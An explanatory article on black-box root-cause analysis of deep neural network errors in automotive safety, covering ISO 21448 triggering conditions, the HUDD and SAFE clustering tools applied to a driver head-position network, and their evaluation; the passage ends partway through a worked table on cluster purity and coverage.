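# Black-box root-cause analysis of deep neural network errors in safety-critical systems

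## What counts as a root cause in a neural network, and why it is hard to find

A deep neural network (DNN) is a many-layered mathematical model that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Cars, robots and medical devices use DNNs to interpret images, but the networks misread some of them. In root-cause analysis, engineers try to establish under what conditions a network goes wrong and what change would prevent or reduce the errors. The analysis is black-box if they use only the network's inputs, its outputs and the correct answers, without looking inside the network. Most of the research comes from the car industry, and it is unclear how far the findings apply to surgical robots or hospital scanners.

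### A camera that watches the driver

*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) studies a DNN that classifies the position of a driver's head in pictures from a camera inside the car. IEE, a supplier of sensing equipment to the car industry, was developing the network. The network assigns each picture to one of nine classes: straight, turned left, turned right, four diagonal positions (top-left, bottom-left, top-right, bottom-right), reclined, and looking up.

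The pictures came from a simulator that draws human heads. Simulated pictures are easy to produce, and because the simulator's settings fix the angle of the head, each picture gets a correct label without manual labeling. The researchers used 16,013 of them as the training set. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, until the outputs mostly agree with the labels. The researchers then tested the network on a test set of 2,825 other pictures. It misclassified 1,580 of them, so its accuracy was 44.07%.

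Those 1,580 pictures are the failing images, or "error-inducing" images in much of the literature. A network that chooses between classes fails when its output differs from the correct label. A network that outputs measurements needs a tolerance, since it will almost never hit the correct value exactly. *HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022), which describes a tool for debugging DNNs, counts such an output as an error when its loss, a measure of its distance from the correct value, exceeds a threshold. For a related IEE network that locates 27 points on a face, the engineers suggested a threshold of four pixels on average.

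The network was 94.45% accurate on its training set but only 44% accurate on the test set, according to Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*. The simulator generated the training heads from six digital face models and the test heads from a different one. The researchers chose this split to imitate real driving, where most drivers will be people who weren't in the training set.

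How an engineer can explain the 1,580 failures depends on their access to the network. White-box analysis uses the network's weights, its activations (the values each unit, or neuron, computes for a given picture) or its gradients (how strongly the output responds to small changes). One white-box technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from an output and scores each neuron's contribution to it. For a network that predicts where an eye is looking, the scores showed that one output depended mostly on the pupil and part of the eyelid. Black-box analysis uses only the pictures, the network's outputs and the correct labels.

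Engineers often have to use black-box analysis because, according to Attaoui and colleagues, companies frequently outsource the development of their DNNs or buy off-the-shelf DNNs they cannot modify. Even with full access, engineers must adapt the relevance formula to each type of layer, and not every team has the skill. The researchers give no figures for how common these obstacles are. A company that buys a finished network may well lack the training set too, which strongly affects what it can conclude.

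### What the safety standards ask engineers to find

ISO 26262, the international functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines functional safety narrowly as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Its requirements cover random hardware failures, such as a memory chip that corrupts a value, and systematic failures, such as a bug in the program that crops the driver's picture. These requirements are based on the assumption that the function would be safe if everything worked as designed. A head-position network can break that assumption, because it can misread more than half of its test pictures even when the hardware and code have no faults.

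ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with the hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned. It attributes them to "functional insufficiencies", which means that either the specification is incomplete, as when it omits an uncommon road sign, or the technology is not capable enough, as when a sensor's range is too short. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) point out in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* that ISO 21448 does not explicitly mention DNNs. Its introduction does name machine learning, however, and a table there places the insufficiencies of AI algorithms within the standard's scope. ISO is preparing a second edition, which was a working draft in July 2026.

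An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. ISO (2022) defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a driving scenario that starts a system reaction which contributes to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The insufficiency is the low accuracy of the perception, and the triggering condition is whatever in the scene led to the mistake. ISO does not identify that condition in the example, and the purpose of root-cause analysis is to find it.

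ISO calls a circumstance a "potential triggering condition" when engineers suspect, but have not yet established, that it can start the reaction. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) treats rain and far distance as potential triggering conditions for a network that detects cars from laser-scanner data. Shared features that someone identifies by looking through failing images are also only potential triggering conditions.

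ISO describes a highway assistance system in which harm requires three things at once: one triggering condition makes the car follow a wrong path, another prevents the driver-monitoring camera from detecting inattention, and the driver is inattentive. Engineers can rate such a hazard by its severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability before they know what makes the camera fail. In ISO 21448, engineers evaluate the risk first, then search for triggering conditions, and then judge whether the system's response to those conditions is acceptable.

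Fahmy and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 21448, the forerunner of the current standard, suggests that developers find such conditions by measuring accuracy on simulated or real images and then inspecting the failing images by hand. Even if accuracy is high, the engineers remain liable for hazardous scenarios that the test set under-represents.

### Three meanings of "root cause"

Fahmy and colleagues define a root cause as a source of a defect that, when removed, reduces or eliminates the defect. They then describe root-cause analysis for DNNs as characterising the inputs that lead to wrong results. The two differ because an engineer can correctly characterise the failing images ("the right eye is hidden") without knowing whether the failures would stop if the eye were visible.

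In one example, a network labels most female doctors as nurses. Someone inspects the misclassified images and notices that the doctors in them have long hair. The training set also has a severe gender imbalance. The long hair, the imbalance, and whatever the network learned to compute from hair could each be called the root cause.

Long hair is a property of the input. In the head-position case, the corresponding properties include a hidden eye and a head angle close to the border between two classes. Fahmy and colleagues sorted the failing head-position images into 17 groups, 15 of which matched head angles they had listed beforehand as likely to cause errors. The images in the other two groups unexpectedly shared visible white teeth, which did not appear in the training images. The researchers suggest that teeth may cause errors because they stand out in grey pictures.

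The gender imbalance is a defect of development, something people did or failed to do while building the network. Missing training images and wrong labels are also development defects, as is a missing output class, which is harder to spot. The IEE network for gaze direction had eight classes, from top-left to bottom-right, and none for an eye looking at the middle. The researchers derived each label from the angle of the gaze, so a picture of an eye looking almost straight ahead still received one of the eight labels because of a tiny deviation. These pictures formed their own group of failures. More training images with the same labels would hardly have helped, since the network had no class for the correct answer.

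A defect in the learned computation is a fault in what the trained weights do. For example, a network might use hair length to help tell doctors from nurses, or rely on an eye that is hidden when the head turns. Either bad data or the network's design can cause such a defect. Pavlitska and colleagues separate limitations that come from a DNN's "nurture", such as biased data, insufficient training or poor labelling, from those that come from its "nature", meaning intrinsic properties of the architecture. Better data often fixes the first kind, while architectural limitations are harder to remove. It can be difficult to tell which kind caused a given error. For example, networks' vulnerability to maliciously altered images may not result from poor training alone.

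Tracing an input property back to a development defect is useful to a safety engineer because developers can act on the defect. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) does this for an automated car that passes parked vehicles. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in an area hidden from the car's sensors. The defect is in the specification, which did not mention hidden areas that may contain pedestrians. This gap leads to a requirement that the training set contain labelled hidden areas. The analysts in this example can consult the specification, but an engineer who starts from failing images has less information to work with.

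With black-box access, an engineer can observe input properties but must infer the development defect, and several defects often fit the same observation. For example, Attaoui and colleagues found groups of failing images in which the head's angle was close to the border between two classes, and they attributed these failures to a training set without heads near the border. This is plausible, but some of the errors would probably remain with any amount of training data, because the class changes at ten degrees, and heads at nine and eleven degrees look almost identical but have different labels. Counting the training images near the border would help to decide, but a company without the training set cannot do this. Sometimes the fault is in the test and not in the network, as with one group of failing gaze images that showed face positions unlikely in reality, which the researchers attributed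 to their limited control over the simulator.

Attaoui and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not determine the underlying cause automatically. They advise engineers to check the groups for major problems such as a missing class, then retrain with more images, and change the network's architecture if accuracy still falls short. Engineers therefore infer the cause from which fix works. This does not reveal the defect in the learned computation, because no number of images and outputs will identify the weights responsible.

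### Why failures are hard to attribute

In conventional software, a programmer can trace a wrong output to the faulty line and correct it. There is no such line in a DNN, whose layers contain hundreds of neurons with parameters set by training. Fahmy and colleagues note that engineers therefore cannot understand a DNN's predictions by reading it. Repairs are also hard to locate, because retraining can change weights throughout the network. If the failures with hidden eyes stop after retraining, engineers cannot tell which change stopped them.

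The number of failures does not show how many causes there are. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), who present *CAFD*, a method for selecting test images that are likely to fail, observe that a single fault can make many inputs fail. Of two test sets with 500 failures each, one might expose three faults and the other thirty. The researchers define faults as the distinct root causes of failures but cannot count them directly, so they estimate the number by grouping failing images with similar features and treating each group as one fault. This assumes that failures that look alike have the same cause.

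Input properties also tend to occur together. In COCO, a public collection of photographs, a computer mouse and a laptop often appear in the same picture, which Attaoui and colleagues cite as a reason why networks have trouble telling them apart. Sometimes one property causes another. When drivers turn their head to the right, the right eye is hidden from the camera, and the researchers consider this a plausible reason for failure in one group of head-position images. If they are right, a second camera at a different angle might help, but if the turn itself causes the failures, the network may just need more training images of turned heads. Datasets can also differ in several ways at once. Patel and Jung compared detectors on two public driving datasets and declined to treat the change of dataset as a triggering condition, because the sensor, the location, the mix of objects and the trained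 detector all changed with it.

A single picture may contain more than one sufficient cause. If a head is near a class border and also shows its teeth, either property alone might produce the wrong answer. An engineer who removes the teeth would then find that the network still fails, and may wrongly conclude that the teeth are not a cause. Conversely, two properties that are harmless separately can interact to produce a failure. ISO allows for this in its definition, noting that several conditions can build up gradually until the behaviour becomes hazardous.

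A property that every test image shares is even harder to detect. All the test heads in the IEE case came from one face model, so the unfamiliar face appears in all 1,580 failures and all 1,245 successes, and no comparison within the test set can reveal its effect. The only evidence of that effect is the drop in accuracy from 94.45% to 44.07%, and other factors could have contributed to that drop.

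A network can have high average accuracy and still fail under rare conditions. Fahmy and colleagues describe a simulator of eye images that spreads the horizontal angle of the head evenly between 160 and 220 degrees. At the two extremes, one eye is barely visible and the network may be unsafe. If the simulator works in whole degrees, those extremes are 2 of 61 angles, or about 3% of the images, so a network that failed on all of them could still be 97% accurate. Large datasets help less than their size suggests, because successive frames of one recording resemble each other. Patel and Jung therefore counted each continuous recording as a single observation when they tried to show that a car detector kept its share of wrong detections below a set limit. Counted that way, neither of their two datasets had enough data to show that the detector met any limit.

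A network's failures change when developers retrain it. Attaoui and colleagues trained the head-position network ten times and obtained between 1,371 and 2,089 failing images. For a network that detects whether the eyes are open, the range was 409 to 557. Each run also used a new division of the images into training and test sets, so the experiment does not separate the effect of randomness in training from the effect of different test images. Either way, a cause that an engineer finds in one trained network may not apply to the supplier's next version.

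### Turned heads and shadows

Properties that occur together can mislead engineers looking for a root cause. Suppose engineers run a head-position network on 1,000 pictures and record whether the driver's head is turned and whether a shadow falls across the face. Turning away from the light puts part of the face in shadow, so the two properties usually coincide.

| Pictures | Number | Failures | Failure rate |
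|---|---|---|---|
| Turned head, shadow | 180 | 90 | 50% |
| Turned head, no shadow | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Shadow, head not turned | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Neither | 780 | 39 | 5% |

Of the 200 pictures with a shadow, 91 fail (45.5%), compared with 49 of the 800 without one (6.1%). The failure rate is more than seven times as high for pictures with a shadow only because they are more likely to show a turned head. Pictures of turned heads fail half the time and other pictures fail 5% of the time, whether or not there is a shadow.

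An engineer who follows the usual practice of inspecting only the failing images will not find this out. Of the 140 failures, 100 show a turned head, 91 show a shadow, and 90 show both. If the engineer groups the failures that look most alike, the group will probably consist of the 90 that show both, which cannot be used to tell the effects of the two properties apart. The engineer also cannot calculate the failure rates in the table, because each rate requires a count of the images on which the network succeeded.

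Fixing the wrong cause would waste money. Suppose the company installs an extra lamp that removes every shadow. If the failure rate for each head position stays the same, the 200 pictures of turned heads still produce 100 failures and the other 800 pictures still produce 40, for an unchanged total of 140. If developers instead reduce the failure rate for turned heads to 5%, the total falls to 50.

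A slight change in the numbers gives a different cause with almost the same set of failures. If only 1 of the 20 turned heads without shadow had failed, instead of 10, turned heads and shadows would each be harmless alone, but the combination would fail half the time. The engineer would have 131 failing images to look at instead of 140, including the same 90 that show both properties.

Only the 40 pictures that show one property without the other help distinguish these explanations, and 40 is a small sample. With 10 failures in 20 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate of turned heads without shadow runs from about 27% to 73%. A shadow could raise or lower the failure rate of turned heads by twenty percentage points and the table might not show it. Turned heads also remain a potential triggering condition, because the table does not record whether the eyes are hidden.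 To separate such candidates directly, engineers need experiments that change the input, such as testing a second picture of the same head at the same angle without the shadow.

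## Grouping failing images by visual similarity

An engineer who looks through 1,580 failing head-position images one at a time can easily miss a condition that affects only 20 of them. Researchers at the University of Luxembourg, working with IEE, wrote two programs that sort failing images into groups of similar ones, called root cause clusters. The engineer then inspects a few images from each cluster and tries to identify what they have in common. The earlier program, HUDD, measures similarity using data from inside the DNN, while its black-box successor, SAFE, uses only the images.

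### HUDD and its heatmaps

HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs) starts with the relevance score that layer-wise relevance propagation gives to each neuron. The scores for one layer form a grid called a heatmap. The head-position network uses the AlexNet design, and a heatmap of its eighth layer has 169 × 256 entries, or 43,264 numbers per image. Fahmy and colleagues reasoned that images failing for the same reason should have similar heatmaps, because the same neurons would have produced the wrong output.

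HUDD rescales the heatmaps so that each entry lies between 0 and 1, then computes the Euclidean distance between the heatmaps of every pair of images. With 1,580 images, there are 1,247,410 pairs.

HUDD feeds the distances into hierarchical agglomerative clustering. Every image starts as its own cluster, and each step merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variance within clusters (Ward linkage), until only one cluster is left. HUDD then picks the level of this hierarchy beyond which more clusters would hardly reduce the distances inside them. It repeats this for each layer of the DNN and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters.

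The clusters may not match the network's wrong answers. For example, the gaze-direction network had no class for eyes looking at the middle. HUDD put these eyes in one cluster, even though the network had classified some as top-centre and others as top-left. Another cluster also contained images misclassified as top-centre, but in those the gaze was close to the border with top-right. Sorting the failures by wrong answer would have grouped the top-centre errors from both clusters together.

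HUDD takes a lot of computation. Fahmy and colleagues report that its clustering step took between 40 minutes and 14 hours, depending on the DNN. HUDD also requires white-box access to the DNN. Another problem, according to Attaoui and colleagues, is that only a small share of a layer's neurons may matter for a particular error, so thousands of tiny differences in irrelevant neurons can add up and distort the distance between two images.

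### How SAFE turns images into clusters

SAFE (Safety Analysis based on Feature Extraction) needs the DNN under analysis only to identify which test images fail. It then works from the failing images alone, clustering them by visual similarity. It also uses the clusters to choose new images for retraining.

To compare the images, SAFE passes each one through VGG-16, a separate 16-layer network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. SAFE discards VGG-16's classification and uses the numbers from a late layer as the image's feature vector. Two pictures of heads at the same angle should have similar feature vectors. The analysis remains black-box because SAFE reads only the internals of VGG-16, which anyone can download, and not those of the supplier's network.

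Attaoui and colleagues expect SAFE to work better on pictures of objects that ImageNet covers, and they state that its classes include cars, faces and eyes. The standard list of 1,000 classes includes several kinds of car but no class for faces or eyes. Many ImageNet photographs show people, so VGG-16's training images included faces, but the model was never trained to tell one head position from another.

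VGG-16 accepts only images of 224 × 224 pixels, so SAFE has to shrink the originals. Attaoui and colleagues write that they do this with the reshape function of NumPy, a library for numerical computing. But that function only rearranges the numbers an array already holds, as they say in a footnote, so it cannot reduce the 307,200 pixels of a 640 × 480 image to 50,176. The program must therefore resize the images in some other way. *SAFE* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024), a later description of the tool, mentions downsampling and lists the image library Pillow, which has resizing functions. The mistake is probably in the wording and not in the experiment.

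Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces each feature vector from 512 numbers to 256. Many of the 512 are correlated across images, so the information they carry overlaps. PCA finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the features' covariance matrix, in order of decreasing eigenvalue. If *m* is the average vector and *w*₁ to *w*₂₅₆ are the first 256 directions, an image with vector *x* has the new coordinates *w*ₖ · (*x* − *m*) for *k* = 1 to 256.

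Attaoui and colleagues tried vector lengths at every power of two from 2 to 256 and chose 256 because it gave the best-separated clusters. It was also the longest they tried, so the experiment does not show whether shortening the vectors improves the clusters. The researchers' publications also give inconsistent dimensions. In the 2024 description of the tool, PCA reduces each vector from 4,096 numbers to 256, which would fit the layer that Attaoui and colleagues say they used. The notebook they released with their data is the better source of settings for anyone repeating the analysis. SAFE's components follow common practice, and in *DNN Explanation for Safety Analysis* (2023) the researchers compared 99 ways of building such a pipeline.

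The clustering algorithm is DBSCAN (density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise). It finds regions where many points lie close together and does not need the number of clusters in advance. Its two settings are a distance, epsilon, and a number of points, MinPts. A core point has at least MinPts points within epsilon of it. A border point has fewer, but lies within epsilon of a core point. Any other point is noise and belongs to no cluster. Core points within epsilon of each other go into the same cluster, and each border point joins the cluster of a nearby core point.

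Suppose five points lie on a line at positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with epsilon set to 1 and MinPts to 3, counting the point itself. The points at 2 and 3 are core points because each has a neighbour within epsilon on both sides. The points at 1 and 4 are border points, and the one at 10 is noise. The cluster runs from 1 to 4, although its ends are three times epsilon apart.

Chains like this allow DBSCAN to find long or curved clusters, which Attaoui and colleagues consider an advantage over HUDD. They expect such clusters to contain more similar images. But if the failing heads cover every angle from slightly turned to fully turned, each picture resembles the next, and DBSCAN may group pictures that look quite different.

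SAFE uses the elbow method to set epsilon. It measures the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour and plots these distances from smallest to largest. The curve rises slowly while the images have close neighbours and bends sharply upward when it reaches the isolated ones. SAFE uses the distance at the bend as epsilon.

To set MinPts, SAFE runs DBSCAN with several values and keeps the result with the highest Silhouette index, a measure of how compact and well separated the clusters are. For a given image, let *a* be the average distance to the other images in its cluster and *b* the average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. The standard formula is

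*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*).

An image with *a* = 2 and *b* = 5 scores 0.6. If *a* is 4 instead, it scores 0.2. A negative score means that the image is closer to another cluster than to its own. Attaoui and colleagues print the denominator as max(*b* − *a*), which is almost certainly a misprint. Read literally, it divides *b* − *a* by itself and gives 1 for both images, so the index would not distinguish good clusters from bad ones.

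### Twenty clusters of heads

Attaoui and colleagues demonstrate SAFE on the head-position network, which failed on 1,580 of 2,825 test images. In the text of the example, they give its accuracy as 88.03% instead of 44.07%. The higher figure is the accuracy of the network that detects whether the eyes are open. At 88.03% accuracy, the head-position network would have failed on only about 338 images.

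After feature extraction and PCA, the failures formed a table with 1,580 rows and 256 columns. SAFE set epsilon to 0.9 and MinPts to 9, and DBSCAN found 20 clusters. SAFE saves each cluster in its own folder, with an animation that shows the images one after another.

Images with a hidden left eye and images with a hidden right eye went into separate clusters. Attaoui and colleagues think this is useful because the training set might lack only one of the two kinds. There may also be more clusters than causes. If the network fails whenever either eye is hidden, these two clusters have the same cause.

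At five images per cluster, the engineer looks at 100 images, or 6.3% of the failures. This may save less time than it suggests, because the animations from HUDD show about 100 images a minute, and an engineer could watch all 1,580 failures in 16 minutes. Grouping the images probably helps more than the shorter viewing time, because a pattern is easier to notice when the images that share it appear together.

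DBSCAN can miss a rare condition if it has fewer than MinPts failing images. Attaoui and colleagues describe ten failing images in which the eye is in an unusual position. These form a cluster if MinPts is 10 or less and count as noise if it is higher. They consider values above 10 unlikely in practice, but even at 9, a condition with only eight failing images cannot form its own cluster. SAFE would discard those images as noise or add them to a cluster of similar-looking images.

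Many of the failing images may be noise. Over the ten trainings of the head-position network, a median of only 22% of the failing images were core points. The rest were border points or noise, and the researchers do not report how many were noise. A safety engineer has good reason to inspect the discarded images too, because a condition that is rare in the test set may be common on the road.

### How the clusters scored

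Attaoui and colleagues tested SAFE on six DNNs. Four came from IEE's work and used simulated images. The other two used photographs, one to tell whether a person wears eyeglasses and one to recognise traffic signs. The table's SAFE figures are medians over ten trainings, except for the facial-landmark network, which IEE supplied already trained. The HUDD figures come from a single run.

| Network | Failing images | Clusters (SAFE / HUDD) | Explanatory clusters (SAFE / HUDD) | Unsafe values covered (SAFE / HUDD) |
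|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,602 | 25 / 16 | 86% / 86% | 92% / 71% |
| Eye openness | 492 | 26 / 14 | 100% / 57% | 64% / 50% |
| Head position | 1,519 | 24 / 17 | 90% / 88% | 80% / 60% |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 64 / 71 | not measured | not measured |
| Eyeglasses | 822 | 2 / 14 | not measured | not measured |
| Traffic signs | 2,450 | 9 / 20 | not measured | not measured |

In every case, there are few enough clusters for an engineer to inspect. At five images per cluster, the engineer would look at between about 1% of the failures (for eyeglasses) and 26% (for eye openness). But a low share doesn't help if the clusters are too coarse. SAFE divided roughly 800 eyeglasses failures into only two clusters, and ten images are unlikely to reveal all the reasons for those failures.

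For the simulated images, the researchers could check whether a cluster's images were really alike, because the simulator records the settings of each picture, such as the head's angle or the direction of the lamp. They calculated how much less a setting varies within a cluster than among all the failures:

reduction = 1 − (variance within the cluster) / (variance among all failing images).

If the head's angle has a variance of 200 among all failures and 10 within a cluster, the reduction in variance is 95%. In the median run, all of SAFE's clusters for gaze direction and eye openness had at least one setting with a reduction above 90%, as did 90% of its clusters for head position and for facial landmarks. HUDD's figures were 93% for gaze direction, 29% for eye openness, 82% for head position and 85% for facial landmarks. At a threshold of 80%, all of HUDD's clusters for head position passed,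 compared with 92% of SAFE's.

A 90% reduction in a setting's variance is good evidence that a cluster's images are alike, but a 50% reduction is much weaker evidence. The researchers examined 13 settings for the eye-openness network, whose clusters averaged about 15 images. If the settings varied independently and followed normal distributions, 15 randomly chosen images would show a reduction of at least 50% in at least one setting about 58% of the time, but almost never a reduction of 90%.

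The researchers nevertheless used the 50% threshold to decide which clusters were "explanatory". They first listed "unsafe values" of certain settings, near which they expected errors. For the head's horizontal angle, these were −28.88°, −10°, 0°, 10° and 21.35°. Part of the face is hidden at the outermost values, −10° and 10° are borders between classes, and 0° is the middle position. A cluster is explanatory if one of these settings varies at least 50% less within it than among all failures and has an average close to an unsafe value.

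"Close" means within a quarter of the distance between the two neighbouring unsafe values, so half of each interval counts as close. Between 0° and 10°, for example, averages below 2.5° or above 7.5° are close. A tight cluster at a random horizontal angle would therefore pass half of the time. The vertical angle has its own list of five values, so a randomly placed cluster that is tight in both directions would pass on at least one angle 75% of the time. SAFE's median of 90% is much less impressive compared with that 75%.

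Producing more clusters makes it easier to raise the share of unsafe values captured by at least one cluster, and SAFE produced more clusters than HUDD for all three networks in this comparison. The list of unsafe values also suits some networks better than others. In one run on eye openness, SAFE missed four values, all of them borders between gaze directions. The network only had to decide whether an eye was open, so there was little reason to expect failures at those borders.

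For head position, neither program captured the horizontal value of 21° or the vertical value of −88°. Attaoui and colleagues suggest that the eyes and the shape of the head are hard to see in such pictures, so SAFE sometimes puts these images in the wrong cluster. Alternatively, the network may have seldom failed near these two values, leaving few or no failing images to cluster. The researchers assumed that every unsafe value was equally likely to occur in the test set, but this doesn't guarantee that the network failed at all of them.

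In statistical tests, SAFE outperformed HUDD on coverage for all three networks, and on explanatory clusters for eye openness and head position. Because HUDD takes so long, the researchers ran it once per network and treated its score as a fixed benchmark. The tests therefore don't account for how much HUDD's score would change if someone retrained the network, and they probably make the difference look more certain than it is.

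SAFE uses much less time and memory than HUDD. For the head-position network, extracting SAFE's features took 161 seconds, while generating HUDD's heatmaps took 1,294 seconds. The features took up 1.6 megabytes, compared with 8,839 megabytes for the heatmaps. Across the six networks, SAFE took between 2.5 and 3.5 minutes and HUDD took between 16 and 65 minutes. These times exclude HUDD's calculation of distances between heatmaps, so the full gap is probably wider.

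The evidence on cluster quality comes only from simulated faces and eyes, because the photographs had no recorded settings to check the clusters against. SAFE also found the fewest clusters in the photographs. All six networks received cropped images, which Attaoui and colleagues acknowledge may have made SAFE's task easier. In a picture of a whole street, the feature vector would also reflect the buildings, the sky and the other vehicles. SAFE might then group failures by type of street even when the network had failed because of a small, distant pedestrian.

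### Nineteen students look at clusters

The assumption that five images per cluster are enough comes from an online questionnaire. Attaoui and colleagues recruited 19 doctoral students at the universities of Luxembourg and Ottawa. Most knew the basics of machine learning and a few worked on safety. Each student saw five images from one cluster, ten from another and fifteen from a third. The clusters were chosen at random, each from a different network. The students ticked the statements that described what the images had in common, or "none of the above". Each statement corresponded to an unsafe value, such as a face partly hidden because it is turned to the left.

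The 19 students gave 17 correct answers (89%) with five images, 16 (84%) with ten and 14 (74%) with fifteen. The differences were not statistically significant, with p-values of 1 for five against ten images and 0.4 for five against fifteen. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 69% to 97% for five images and 51% to 88% for fifteen. The researchers conclude that five images are sufficient. The study is too small to show that the number of images makes no difference, but accuracy did not improve with more images.

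Attaoui and colleagues suggest that a larger set of images is more tiring to study and more likely to include images without the common feature. If so, those exceptions are useful because they show that the cluster is mixed. If a fifth of a cluster's images lack the feature, five randomly chosen images will all show it 33% of the time, and fifteen will all show it only 4% of the time. An engineer who looks at five may therefore think that every image in the cluster shares the feature.

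The researchers regard 89% as a lower bound for experienced practitioners, who know the subject better than the students. That is plausible for recognising head angles, but the questionnaire did not test whether the feature the students named had caused the failures. An answer counted as correct if it matched the unsafe value assigned to the cluster, and the students never saw images that the network had classified correctly.

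### Resemblance and cause

SAFE clusters failing images by the similarity of their VGG-16 features, regardless of what information the head-position network used when it failed. Attaoui and colleagues chose the number of PCA coordinates, and SAFE sets MinPts, using the Silhouette index, which measures how well the images separate into clusters. The researchers also checked the extracted features by looking at whether the clusters were visually consistent. These steps help produce groups of similar images, but none of them tests whether the similarity is related to the errors.

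Suppose the head-position network classified every picture correctly, but a loose cable corrupted its answers on 1,580 of them at random. Nothing visible in those pictures would explain the failures. SAFE would very probably still find clusters, because a random selection would include many heads turned to similar angles. The angles would vary little within each cluster, and at least half of the tight clusters would count as explanatory. An engineer looking through the heads turned to the right would see a hidden eye in many of them and might well conclude that hidden eyes confuse the network.

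Similar images share simulator settings whether or not the network fails on them. Running SAFE on the 1,245 correctly classified images would be a simple control. If those images formed equally tight clusters around the same angles, neither the tightness nor the angles would be evidence about the failures. Attaoui and colleagues do not report this control, and their formula for variance reduction compares each cluster only with the other failing images.

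Counting the similar images that the network handled correctly could reverse a conclusion drawn from a cluster of failing images. The network failed on about 56% of all the test images. Suppose a cluster contains 80 failing images of heads turned to a particular angle. If the network handled 20 similar images correctly, its failure rate at that angle is 80%, and the angle deserves attention. If it handled 120 correctly, the cluster is the same, but the failure rate is 40% and the network does better at that angle than elsewhere. HUDD's clusters have a similar limitation, even though they reflect the network's own computation. Fahmy and colleagues point out that if HUDD assigned new images to the nearest cluster, images that the network handles correctly would also end up in root cause clusters.

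A cause may also not form a cluster of its own. If dim light made the network fail at every head angle, the dim images might still differ from one another mainly in head position. SAFE would then spread them across clusters based on head position, and an engineer who inspected five images from each cluster could easily overlook the lighting.

Attaoui and colleagues write only that similarities within a cluster "may suggest" the cause, and leave the judgement to engineers. In their 2024 description, they add that engineers use domain knowledge to estimate how likely a scenario is and how it would affect the system. They also report that experts at IEE, including safety engineers and chief technology officers, confirmed the quality and usefulness of the results over several meetings, but they don't say how the experts reached this view. They chose measurements based on simulator settings over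 a study with practitioners because few people know both safety analysis and DNNs.

Engineers' judgement is most reliable when they can check a cluster against something other than the images. For the cluster of eyes looking at the middle, they could read the network's list of classes and see that the right one was missing. They have no similar list to check whether a hidden eye causes errors. That explanation sounds right because people also find it harder to judge where someone is facing when they can see only one eye, but the network may not depend on the eyes at all.

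## How well clustering recovers known causes, and what access to internals adds

Researchers need failures with known causes to check whether clusters of failing images correspond to causes. The labels in an ordinary test set record what each image shows, such as a head turned to the left, but not why the network's output was wrong. People cannot reliably identify the causes by inspecting the images, because two engineers may disagree about whether an image is too dark.

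Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, created failures with planted causes. They altered images that a DNN had handled correctly, for example by darkening them, so that the DNN failed. The alteration must therefore have contributed to each failure. They then compared 99 pipelines, or combinations of processing steps, based on SAFE and HUDD on these images.

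### Nine planted causes

All six DNNs in the comparison have automotive uses. Four use simulated images, one each to determine gaze direction, eye openness, head position, and whether a back seat is empty or holds a child or an adult. The other two use photographs from a dashboard camera, one to predict the steering angle and the other to locate nearby cars.

| Planted cause | Alteration | Networks |
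|---|---|---|
| Noise | Random changes in colour or brightness | All six |
| Blur | A blur with a radius of 30 pixels | All six |
| Darkness | A brightness factor of 0.3 | All six |
| Scaling | A smaller image on a black background | All six |
| Mask, hand, sunglasses, eyeglasses | A drawn shape over part of the face | Head position |
| Everyday object | An object absent from the training images, such as a washing machine | Back seat |

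This gives 29 combinations of network and cause, and in 24 of them the alteration affects the whole image. The researchers altered 20 to 90 images for each combination, for a total of 1,990. They also added some unaltered failing images for each network, because a real set of failures would contain causes that nobody planted.

A pipeline first turns each image into a feature vector. Attaoui and colleagues tried 11 kinds of vector. Eight came from four networks trained on ImageNet (VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception-V3 and Xception), each with and without fine-tuning (further training on images from the task at hand). The other three came from HUDD's heatmaps, heatmaps of the input pixels, and an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. The pipeline then shortens the vectors with PCA or UMAP, or leaves them unchanged. It clusters them with DBSCAN, HDBSCAN (a variant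 that allows clusters of different densities) or K-means, which assigns each image to the nearest of *K* cluster centres. With three options for shortening and three for clustering, the 11 kinds of vector give 99 pipelines.

### Purity and coverage

The purity of a cluster is the largest share of its images that belong to one planted cause:

purity(*C*) = max over causes *f* of (images in *C* with cause *f*) / (images in *C*).

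A pipeline's purity is the average purity of its clusters, excluding clusters with no planted images, because the causes of the natural failures are unknown.

A cluster covers a cause if at least 90% of its images have that cause. The coverage of a pipeline is then

coverage = (planted causes that at least one cluster covers) / (all planted causes).

Consider a made-up set of failures with four planted causes: blur, darkness, mask and noise.

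| Cluster | Images | Purity | Cause covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 blurred | 100% | Blur |
| B | 9 dark, 1 noisy | 90% | Darkness |
| C | 6 masked, 2 blurred | 75% | None |
| D | 5 blurred | 100% | Blur |
| E | 6 natural failures | Not counted | None |

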